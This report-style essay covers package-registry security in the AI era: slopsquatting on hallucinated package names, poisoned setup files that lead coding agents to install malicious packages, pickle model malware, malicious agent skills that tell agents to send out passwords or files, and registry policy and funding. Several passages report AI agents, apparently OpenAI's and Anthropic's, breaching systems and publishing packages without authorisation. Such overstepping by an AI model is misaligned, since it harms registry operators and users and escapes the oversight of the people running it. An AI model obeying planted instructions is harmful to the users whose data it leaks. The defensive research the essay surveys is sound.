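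The better argument is that AI makes it easier to fake some of the signs people use to judge a package. Sonatype, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says hurried developers will probably install anything with mostly comprehensible code, a legitimate-looking description and a reasonable number of downloads. A language model can write the code and description almost for free, and bots can inflate the download count.

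AI models could also make floods harder to group. Floods have been easy to group because their packages were near-copies, but a spammer could now have a model write each one from scratch. The timing, the accounts and the addresses that receive stolen data would still connect the packages. AI-written packages can also share obvious traits, as in May, when hundreds of gems had "oai" in their names.

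### Names that models make up

A language model that writes a program often tells the user which packages to install, and sometimes one of them does not exist. Normally the installation fails, but an attacker can put similar questions to the same model, note the names it makes up and publish malicious packages under them. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this. Slopsquatters can collect likely names in advance instead of guessing how people will mistype real ones, as typosquatters must.

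The standard measurement comes from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, who tested 16 models. They took real questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and had a model write more questions from the descriptions of popular packages. This produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers then collected package names in three ways:

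- They read any install commands in the model's answer.
- They showed the model its own code and asked which packages it needed.
- They repeated the original question and asked which packages the task needed.

Of 2.23 million package names collected from AI models, 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from PyPI and npm. These were made up of 205,474 different names, many of them repeated. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the names they gave, and open models invented 21.7%.

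Attackers benefit most from invented package names that a model repeats. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. They also cite an earlier researcher who published a package under an invented name, which people then downloaded and other projects came to depend on.

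In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned did not exist, about the same rate as for the best commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek's open model now does as well as the closed models. The comparison with the older study is rough because Churilov took the names only from the code and install commands, while Spracklen and colleagues also questioned the models about them. The models could not look anything up, so an agent that can search the registry should do better. Stronger models have also come out since.

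All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registers one could reach customers of several AI companies at once. Churilov estimates that a search for such names costs about $1,160. Some are unavailable, though, because PyPI bans certain names and treats some different spellings as the same name. Its security team reported that these rules left 41 of the names on an earlier, longer list open to registration.

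Churilov's list was accidentally public from 30 April to 7 November 2026. During that period, somebody registered 1 of the 104 listed names and 24 of the 2,178 other names that the models had invented, or about 1% of each. The sample was so small that it could have revealed only a large effect of publication. Churilov found a malware record for one of the 25 new packages and did not inspect the contents of most of the others. If registrations were spread evenly over the invented names, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a name that somebody had since registered, usually for a package with no known malware.

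This risk is small for one developer but adds up over all the code that models write. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it. Attackers have evidently found some of these names attractive before, and a registry can protect those names by never letting anyone register them again.

Smaller models do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight, some of them small enough for an ordinary laptop, and 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Letting the models consult retrieved information first cut this to 11.5%. The 24.7% figure would have been 32.3% if the researchers had mistaken Python's built-in modules for missing packages. Churilov made a similar mistake in earlier versions, and correcting it lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, so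 older and higher figures may be inflated.

Checking that a package exists before installing it blocks names a model has invented, unless someone has already registered them. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on the user's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A lookup would have approved all of these, but the researchers caught them with a second check, a statistical model that weighs the name and the package's details on PyPI.

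### Versions that do not exist

The most often quoted figure on this subject is that 28% of AI-recommended upgrades are hallucinations. It comes from Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded*, for which the company asked GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, to recommend upgrades for 36,870 software components. In 10,235 cases (27.76%), GPT-5 recommended a nonexistent version of a real package.

A nonexistent version of a real package is more a nuisance than a danger. Only the package's owner can publish new versions, so outsiders can't register the missing one and the installation fails. The model rated 3.7% of its answers as high-confidence, and 98% of those named real versions, compared with just over half of its low-confidence answers.

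GPT-5 also recommended existing releases of color and color-string to which attackers had added code that steals cryptocurrency. The hijack happened after the model's training data ended, so only a live check could have revealed it.

Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* repeated the exercise with newer models, and the best of them invented about 6% of versions. They also advised leaving about a third of components alone, up from about 17% for the older models. Sonatype presents this caution as a hidden drawback, because the most cautious models left 800 to 900 serious known flaws in place. But by its own figures, 93 to 95% of the advice to change nothing concerned versions without known flaws. Sonatype sells a service that gives agents live registry data, and it compared that service with models that had no such data. The comparison doesn't cover agents that can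 look up versions on npm.

Agents with tools still often choose old versions. *YUL* (2026) found that coding agents wrote an outdated dependency into a new project in 29% of runs with Anthropic's Opus and 39% with DeepSeek. A cooldown protects users by keeping them a few days behind the latest release, but a model that relies on its memory may be a year behind, which gives attackers time to study the flaws that later versions fixed.

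### Agents that do as the setup file says

Someone who asks a coding agent to set up a project expects it to read the project's instructions and install the packages they list. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested what happens if an attacker has edited those instructions. The researchers built Python projects with a trap in the documentation or settings, then asked agents to install everything, without mentioning security. They tried nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs a model's commands and decides which need the user's permission. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged the package before installing it.

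| Trap | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling, such as "tranformers" | 268 of 270 (99%) |
| Plausible variant, such as "azurecore" for azure-core | 217 of 270 (80%) |
| Instructions that add an unknown web server as a package source | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Extra package source hidden in the list of requirements | 25 of 90 (28%) |
| Version with a published security flaw | 0 of 270 (0%) |
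| Error message that tells the agent to install a package | 90 of 90 (100%) |

The agents judged package names well but did badly on almost everything else. Developers often add a second package source for legitimate reasons, such as installing a company's private packages, and the agents seem to have treated this as routine. They treated an install command in an error message as suspicious but accepted a similar command in the project's own files.

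The results also depended on the harness. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted source on the local machine in all 10 runs under the company's own harness, Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 under GitHub's Copilot CLI. By contrast, Sonnet 4.6 caught an untrusted source on the public web in all 10 runs under Copilot CLI but in none of 10 under Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf think that Claude Code's pause before each command gives the model time to act on warning signs it has found, while Copilot CLI's built-in instructions make the model more cautious about unfamiliar web addresses. A company therefore can't judge the safety of its agents by the model alone.

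The experiment had no human comparison group, which matters because people also install packages carelessly. Bagmar and Saraf found the misspelling "tdqm", for the popular package tqdm, in more than 960 lists of requirements on GitHub. Agents may well be safer than people when a package name is obviously misspelled. For flawed versions, Bagmar and Saraf cite another study that compared agents and people directly, using 117,062 changes to projects' dependencies. Agents chose a version with a known flaw in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%. The agents' rate was about 50% higher, but far below the 100% in the experiment, where the instructions asked for the flawed version by number.

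Telling an agent to be careful helps only with the danger that the instruction names. When the researchers told OpenAI's models to examine names and sources, detection of the hidden source rose from 0 to 93%, but detection of the flawed version stayed at zero. A separate instruction to check versions raised Sonnet 4.6's detection from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10. The models had the knowledge but didn't use it unprompted. Bagmar and Saraf got the most reliable results from an ordinary program that checks the name, source and version before any installation starts. The program doesn't depend on the model's judgement and would protect people too.

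### Model files that run code

Hugging Face is a public site where almost anyone can upload AI models, much as PyPI is for Python code. A model is mostly numbers, which are harmless on their own, but many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can also contain commands that run when somebody loads the file. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of the models it studied on Hugging Face were available only as pickles, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

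Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, loaded models in isolation and recorded what each one did to the computer. Of 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, 41 were malicious, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two similar sites. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One of these posed as a language model and gave its author remote control of the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. By 19 August the researchers had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, two of them real-world malware.

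The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers' tool caught only five of the eight malicious models they confirmed, with the help of other scanners, in a sample of 10,000. Those other scanners raised 565 alarms between them to find the eight, a base-rate problem familiar to PyPI's maintainers.

Hugging Face scans uploads with PickleScan, which looks for a list of dangerous commands. In the researchers' test, PickleScan recognised 56% of the 41 models. Attackers get past it by using an unlisted command that does the same thing or by compressing the file in a way it can't read. Hugging Face disabled access to one of the summer's malicious models after the researchers reported it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI's agents also compromised Hugging Face itself in July 2026.

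Code registries cannot ban code, but model hubs mostly could, because models rarely contain any. Formats such as SafeTensors store only a model's numbers, so no code runs when the file loads. If the popular models moved to such formats and users refused the rest, most attacks of this kind would disappear without better scanners. PickleBall reports that downloads of pickle models were still rising, which suggests that the move will take years.

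### Skills that give orders

A skill is a set of written instructions for an agent on how to do a task, sometimes with scripts attached. ClawHub is the public store of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and messages. In early February 2026, Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It traced 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

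One malicious skill claimed to summarise YouTube videos, and its professional-looking page told users to install another program first. On a Mac, this program was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners can't look inside. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found this kind of fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were conventional malware packaged as skills.

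*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that publishing a skill on ClawHub required one text file and an account at least a week old. Arch users proposed a similar waiting period for the AUR in June, but ClawHub's attackers got around it by preparing their accounts in advance. The same paper reports that twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills, 677 of them from one account. *ASTELD* (2026) attributes only 354 to the busiest account, perhaps because it covers an earlier stage of the campaign. By either count, a cap of ten skills per account would have hindered the campaign far more than the week's wait did.

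Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary by a factor of about 100. The security company Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the store's first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found it in under 1% of a much larger collection. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts only cases confirmed by hand. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a survey of several stores that counted only skills whose behaviour confirmed the suspicion that they were malicious.

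| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | 8% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 | 76 | 2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Survey cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |

Much of the difference comes from the size of the store. Zhao and colleagues examined more than twenty times as many skills as Koi's first audit but found fewer than twice as many malicious ones, so the share would have fallen even if nobody had removed anything. The highest percentages come from a few weeks when one campaign hit a small, new store. They show what can happen when a store opens with hardly any checks, but they are a poor guide to a user's risk later in the year.

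Some harmful skills have no close equivalent on npm or PyPI. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing PowerPoint files whose instructions require the agent to run a "backup" script after every edit. The script sends the presentation to a stranger's server. A reviewer has to read the instructions and the script together to spot the theft, because a backup step and an upload each look ordinary on their own. Other harmful skills may contain no code, only a sentence telling the agent to find a password and send it somewhere. Unit 42 points out that a skill can use everything the agent can reach, including accounts where the user is already logged in.

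According to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, OpenClaw responded on 7 February by announcing that VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, would examine every skill. A language model reads each skill's instructions and scripts and describes what they do. ClawHub approves skills that pass, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans everything daily. OpenClaw warned that the scan would miss some skills that do harm through carefully worded instructions.

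Better scanners for skills exist, but they raise many false alarms. Zhao and colleagues built one that translates a skill's written instructions into a simple program, joins it to the skill's scripts and follows the data through both. In a test on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, it caught 95% of the malicious ones but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. At that rate, a scan of all 66,157 skills in their collection would raise over 15,000 false alarms. The researchers also had to run suspicious skills and check them by hand to confirm the 627.

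## Should anyone still be able to publish without prior checks?

ClawHub opened with hardly any checks on publishers, as npm, PyPI and RubyGems had done years earlier. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, instead makes publishers prove that they control a name. Debian, a free operating system built on Linux, and CRAN, the main registry for the statistics language R, have people look at a new package before anyone can install it. *Categorizing package registries* (2025) lists 18 registries that publish without review and 18 that review in some way. The first group includes npm and PyPI, which are both very large. PyPI was adding nearly 900 packages a day in 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), a letter from registry operators and industry bodies.

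### Proving control of a name

Names on Maven Central begin with an internet domain written backwards, so whoever owns example.com can publish under com.example (*Package management namespaces*, 2026). Publishers prove ownership by adding a record to the domain's settings or putting a file on its website. This stops a stranger from publishing under com.google, whereas RubyGems lets anyone take any free name, including one that sounds like Google's. Packagist, the PHP registry, doesn't require such proof for its prefixes, so somebody who registered "google" before Google did would block every name that starts with it.

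Sonatype's *Why Namespacing Matters in Public Open Source Repositories* credits the domain rule with limiting the damage from the first known malicious components on Maven Central. Sonatype runs Maven Central, so it was judging its own design. But the registry was receiving about 200,000 new releases a month at the time, so the rule works at scale.

The rule covers only package names, so it doesn't check code or limit how many packages someone can publish. One domain would have been enough for all 2,000 packages in the May flood, though staff could then have removed everything under that prefix at once. Someone who buys a lapsed domain could also try to claim its names. In November 2025 an automated process copied infected npm packages into Maven Central, and the rule didn't stop it because the process published them under its own name.

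### Review by people

Debian reviewers examine every completely new package, and existing packages that add a new installable component, according to Debian's *Processing Times for the NEW Queue*. They check that Debian may legally distribute the software and that it meets the project's free software guidelines and packaging policy. In *Package Acceptance in Debian*, Tille (2025) blamed delays on the manual review of every file and on legal uncertainty, and worried more about unpredictable waits than long ones. Faraone (2025), one of the reviewers, called the procedure "quite old-school" in *NEW review & revision process (or lack thereof)* and noted that the team rarely published its reasoning.

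*Processing times for the NEW queue* (2025) quotes a count from March 2025, when about 135 packages had been waiting for a median of three weeks and the oldest for about nine months. The median overstates the typical wait, because packages that passed quickly had already left the queue. Levsen (2025), in *every day, 10 packages make it through NEW*, counted 2,913 packages that had passed by mid-November.

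A separate team took over the reviews at the start of 2026, and its immediate goal was to "get the queue down" (LWN, 2026). The team promises to cite a specific rule in every rejection (Debian, *DFSG NEW Queue*). In May, the part of the queue for packages adding a component held seven packages, and those at the top had waited about a day. This suggests that much of the old delay came from staffing and tools, although brand-new packages may take longer.

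CRAN relies more on software. It tests each submission automatically, and a person inspects first-time packages (R Observatory, *Queue Stages*). In the last quarter of 2025, CRAN received 7,066 submissions, according to *Changes on CRAN*. Software alone rejected 31% and accepted 31%, leaving 38% for people to decide. In *CRAN submission status lost*, Ligges (2025) told an author to expect a reply within ten working days, after more than 100 first-time submissions had arrived in three working days. CRAN also stopped taking submissions from 23 December 2025 to 7 January 2026 for holidays and maintenance.

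| Registry | Check before a new package appears | Usual wait | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Confirmed email address, automatic format checks | Seconds | Nearly 900 new packages a day |
| RubyGems | Confirmed email address, automatic format checks | Seconds | About 16 new packages a day |
| npm | Email address, second factor or token, malware scan | About five minutes | Over 30,000 uploads a day |
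| Maven Central | Proof of control over a domain | Time to set up the proof | About 6,600 releases a day in an older count |
| Debian | People check licences and policy | Days to weeks | About 10 new packages a day |
| CRAN | Automatic tests, then a person for newcomers | Up to ten working days | About 77 submissions a day |

Review at these registries mostly checks for things other than malware. *Categorizing package registries* notes that it ranges from packaging quality to security vetting, and that very few projects read source code systematically. Review also doesn't keep the number of packages down. Rickert, who has picked forty notable R packages a month for years, found in *New CRAN Packages* (2026) that CRAN was accepting new packages faster than ever, and asked whether the R community really benefits.

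### The case for an open door

If people reviewed 900 new PyPI packages a day and spent half an hour on each, the work would take 450 hours a day, or 56 people working eight hours a day, every day of the year. That doesn't include new versions of existing packages. Registry operators expect three to five times as many uploads in total, because AI is finding more security flaws that need fixing, according to OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026).

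Open publication also suits small projects, which can't justify a long wait. In the comments on Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026), one developer described adding a feature to his own library and using the new version immediately in another project. With a queue, each package in a chain of three or four would have to wait for the one before it. A registry without reviewers also has nobody who can refuse a package out of dislike or for undisclosed reasons.

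Supporters of checks can point out that a banned uploader can otherwise return within minutes at no cost. An honest developer has to pass a check only once, so checks fall hardest on people who need many identities. To the objection that checks take too much labour, supporters can reply that staff at open registries already spend hours looking at bad packages, but only after publication, when somebody may have installed one.

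### What checks would have stopped

Human review would have prevented most of the May flood's harm, because unapproved gems would not have reached RubyDoc.info. But the flood would have gone into the review queue instead. At Debian's pace, reviewing 2,000 packages would take 200 days. CRAN moved submissions into its queue for first-time packages only about 1,650 times in the last quarter of 2025. Staff could reject obvious junk in bulk, but honest newcomers would still be stuck behind it. Attackers might also use a queue like CRAN's for storage, because it displays waiting packages in public folders.

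Checks on newcomers would also have made tea farming much harder, and they would have blocked the new accounts that adopted old packages at Arch. They would not have stopped the attacks on LiteLLM, axios or TanStack, because those attackers published as the real owners. Domain proof would not have stopped those attacks either, nor would Debian's review, which doesn't cover ordinary new versions of accepted packages.

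In 2024 a person who had become a trusted maintainer of XZ, a compression tool in most Linux systems, hid a backdoor in it. The infected versions reached Debian's development branches but not its stable release, which takes only software that has spent months in testing. That delay protected ordinary users, but checking the maintainer's identity would not have.

So identity checks would have prevented most of the bad uploads in this record but a smaller share of the damage. Registries that adopted them and made no other changes would look much safer in the statistics than they were.

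### A delay for everyone

Some critics would keep publication open but slow down distribution. *Language registries are unstable by default* (2026) compares npm and PyPI with Debian's "unstable" branch, where new versions land as soon as a maintainer uploads them. Debian doesn't expect anyone to run important systems on that branch. Language registries offer only the equivalent of "unstable", so companies use it for production systems without having chosen to.

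Cal Paterson, as summarised by Brockmeier, proposes an upload queue, in which a new version would be public for inspection for some days before the registry offered it for normal installation. Scanners could examine it, and the registry would notify all of the package's maintainers, so the real owner of a hijacked account would learn of the release in time. The delay would also make stolen keys less useful. Paterson prefers this to cooldowns set by each user, because he thinks cooldowns rely on other people getting hacked first. William Woodruff, who had popularised cooldowns, agreed that queues would be better but said registries can't easily take away instant distribution now that publishers expect it.

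Urgent security fixes are the main difficulty. If a maintainer can mark a release as urgent and skip the queue, so can a thief with the maintainer's key. One of Brockmeier's readers suggested requiring a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw, but another replied that anybody can get one. The first answered that an attacker might not want to draw attention by doing so. Debian has a better solution, because its own security team can issue urgent fixes without waiting for the original author. A language registry has no such team, and a dozen volunteers couldn't do the job for 900,000 projects.

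Small versions of the idea already work. Stackage has offered Haskell programmers a tested selection from an open registry for over a decade. gem.coop offers a copy of the RubyGems catalogue that holds back new versions for 48 hours, and a project can switch to it by changing one line in a file. This delay is the most promising of these proposals because it applies to trusted owners and strangers alike and leaves anyone free to publish. Like other cooldowns, it does nothing about junk or stored data.

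### Who runs registries and who pays

A registry needs people who can judge exceptions, and most registries have few. OpenSSF describes teams that often have two or three people and rely on computing credits donated by a handful of sponsors. Companies run some registries as part of their business, as GitHub does with npm, while non-profit foundations run PyPI and RubyGems.

According to *The RubyGems.org takeover* (Brockmeier, 2025), RubyGems had a budget of $1.2 million in 2024 and $1.4 million in 2025. Grants covered about 62%, donated services 15%, and memberships and sponsorships 23%. By June 2025 Ruby Central had not raised enough for the year, and the grants were running out. It had also lost a $250,000 sponsorship, more than a sixth of the budget, when the maker of Sidekiq, a popular Ruby tool, objected to a conference speaker.

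That September, Ruby Central removed several long-time maintainers from the projects behind RubyGems, citing supply-chain security. Many in the community suspected pressure from Shopify, a large sponsor. A board member wrote of a deadline to tighten control or lose funding. Ruby Central's executive director denied that any funding had depended on the removals, and a former Shopify engineer said that ex-colleagues had assured him there was no threat. Nobody has published the documents that would settle the question. The dispute still gives some support to people who distrust gatekeepers, because requiring a registry to approve every package would give more power to anyone who can pressure its managers.

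### The password nobody changed

Ruby Central also made a serious mistake while tightening security. Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025) gives this sequence for the account that controls the registry's servers at Amazon:

1. On 18 September it ended the access of André Arko, a former lead maintainer. It deleted his personal credentials but did not change the shared master password.
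2. About ten hours later, somebody it does not name logged in with that password, changed it, and reduced the rights of authorised staff.
3. On 30 September Arko emailed to say that he still had access. Only then did staff discover that their own copy of the password no longer worked. They regained control an hour after his email.

Ruby Central therefore went eleven and a half days without the master password to its own registry and did not notice. It found no evidence that anyone had altered gems or taken users' data. It blamed itself for not changing the password and for not considering that someone might have kept a copy outside its password manager. Arko (2025) disputes part of this, writing that the operators used a different shared vault and that Ruby Central had still not removed him from it on 9 October.

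Money was part of the background. Ruby Central had been paying Arko's consultancy about $50,000 a year for backup on-call cover and wanted volunteers to take over. Ruby Central says the consultancy offered to continue for free in exchange for server logs containing users' network addresses, and that the board refused. Arko says he has no interest in personal data. In its *Source of Truth Update* (2025), Ruby Central announced two more on-call maintainers and invited companies to lend engineers.

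Checking publishers doesn't protect a registry from someone who controls its servers. Changing a password is easy, but someone has to be responsible for it, and Ruby Central was reorganising its staff, contracts and funding in the same month.

### Asking companies to pay

On 23 September 2025, during the Ruby dispute, the operators of PyPI, Maven Central, crates.io and other registries published a joint statement, reproduced in Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). They complained that a few organisations pay for infrastructure that everybody uses, and that companies' automated systems download the same files repeatedly without keeping copies. Some companies also use registries as free delivery for paid products. The signatories proposed partnerships that reflect usage, paid tiers for heavy users, and extras such as usage statistics. Access for individuals would stay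 free. Ruby Central signed the follow-up letter in May 2026.

A year after the first statement, companies including GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sonatype pledged to take part in such schemes as customers, according to ITPro's *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*. The pledge sets no prices or amounts. GitHub and Sonatype also run registries, so they would be both customers and providers in some of these schemes.

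The pledge also wrongly states that 1.8 million malicious packages needed human analysis and removal "so far in 2026". That figure is Sonatype's running total over several years and includes junk packages. Only about 567,000 of them date from the first half of 2026. The inflated figure helps Sonatype's business as well as the registries' appeal for money. Security vendors do useful work for registries, though. Woodruff's defence of cooldowns relies on vendors having a financial reason to find malware quickly, and they give away many of their findings.

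*Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* (2026) goes further and proposes that registries charge companies and pass a share to the maintainers of the packages those companies use. People would fake the downloads or dependents used to calculate each maintainer's share, as they did with tea. Counting only usage by identified, paying companies would make this harder.

### What operators of AI agents owe a registry

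AI companies add to these costs, and OpenAI's agents did so without the registry knowing whom to call. In the week of the RubyGems report, Anthropic revealed a fourth incident in which its own agents had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Willison asked how many more incidents remained undiscovered. There are no agreed rules yet for what a company should do in such a case, but the RubyGems episode suggests four duties.

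Agents should be identifiable. If a company's agents published only through named accounts and from publicly listed network addresses, registry staff could block them in one step and contact someone responsible. But nobody had asked the May agents to publish anything, so telling them to label their gems would hardly have helped. The company would have to mark or block the traffic where it leaves its own network, and even that would miss the gems that came from RubyDoc.info's servers.

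Prompt notice matters most when identification fails. OpenAI's notice came four months late, and through someone else's report. A rule requiring companies to tell a registry within days of finding their agents there would be weak if they never looked, so the rule also needs to require them to search.

That requires logs, which Kitts and colleagues did not have. A company could give the registry a list of accounts, package names and times without revealing its models' reasoning. For RubyGems, the list would show how many packages there were, whether the June uploads came from accounts staff had missed, and perhaps whether any agent received another user's key.

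Paying for the clean-up is the easiest duty to meet. Even if RubyGems had spent its entire budget on the flood during the four days that sign-ups were closed, the cost would have been about $15,000, based on its 2025 budget. That excludes volunteers' time and work at RubyDoc.info and elsewhere, but several times that sum would still be trivial for OpenAI.

Registries could also charge in advance. In September 2026 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, began testing a tool that charges AI agents between a tenth of a cent and $100 per request, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*. A site can charge everybody or only the bots that Cloudflare has verified. Charging only verified bots would reward agents that hide what they are. Charging everybody ten cents per new package would have cost the tea farmers about $20,700, probably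 more than their tokens were worth. But payment puts off honest people too. One company in Cloudflare's test had found that asking customers for a credit card after the first month cut sign-ups by more than half.

Companies can also keep their agents off the live internet during training and testing. The May agents needed only access to RubyGems, so this restriction has to cover package registries too. The usual alternative is an internal copy of the registry that agents can download from but not upload to. That copy also needs protection, since OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own package store.
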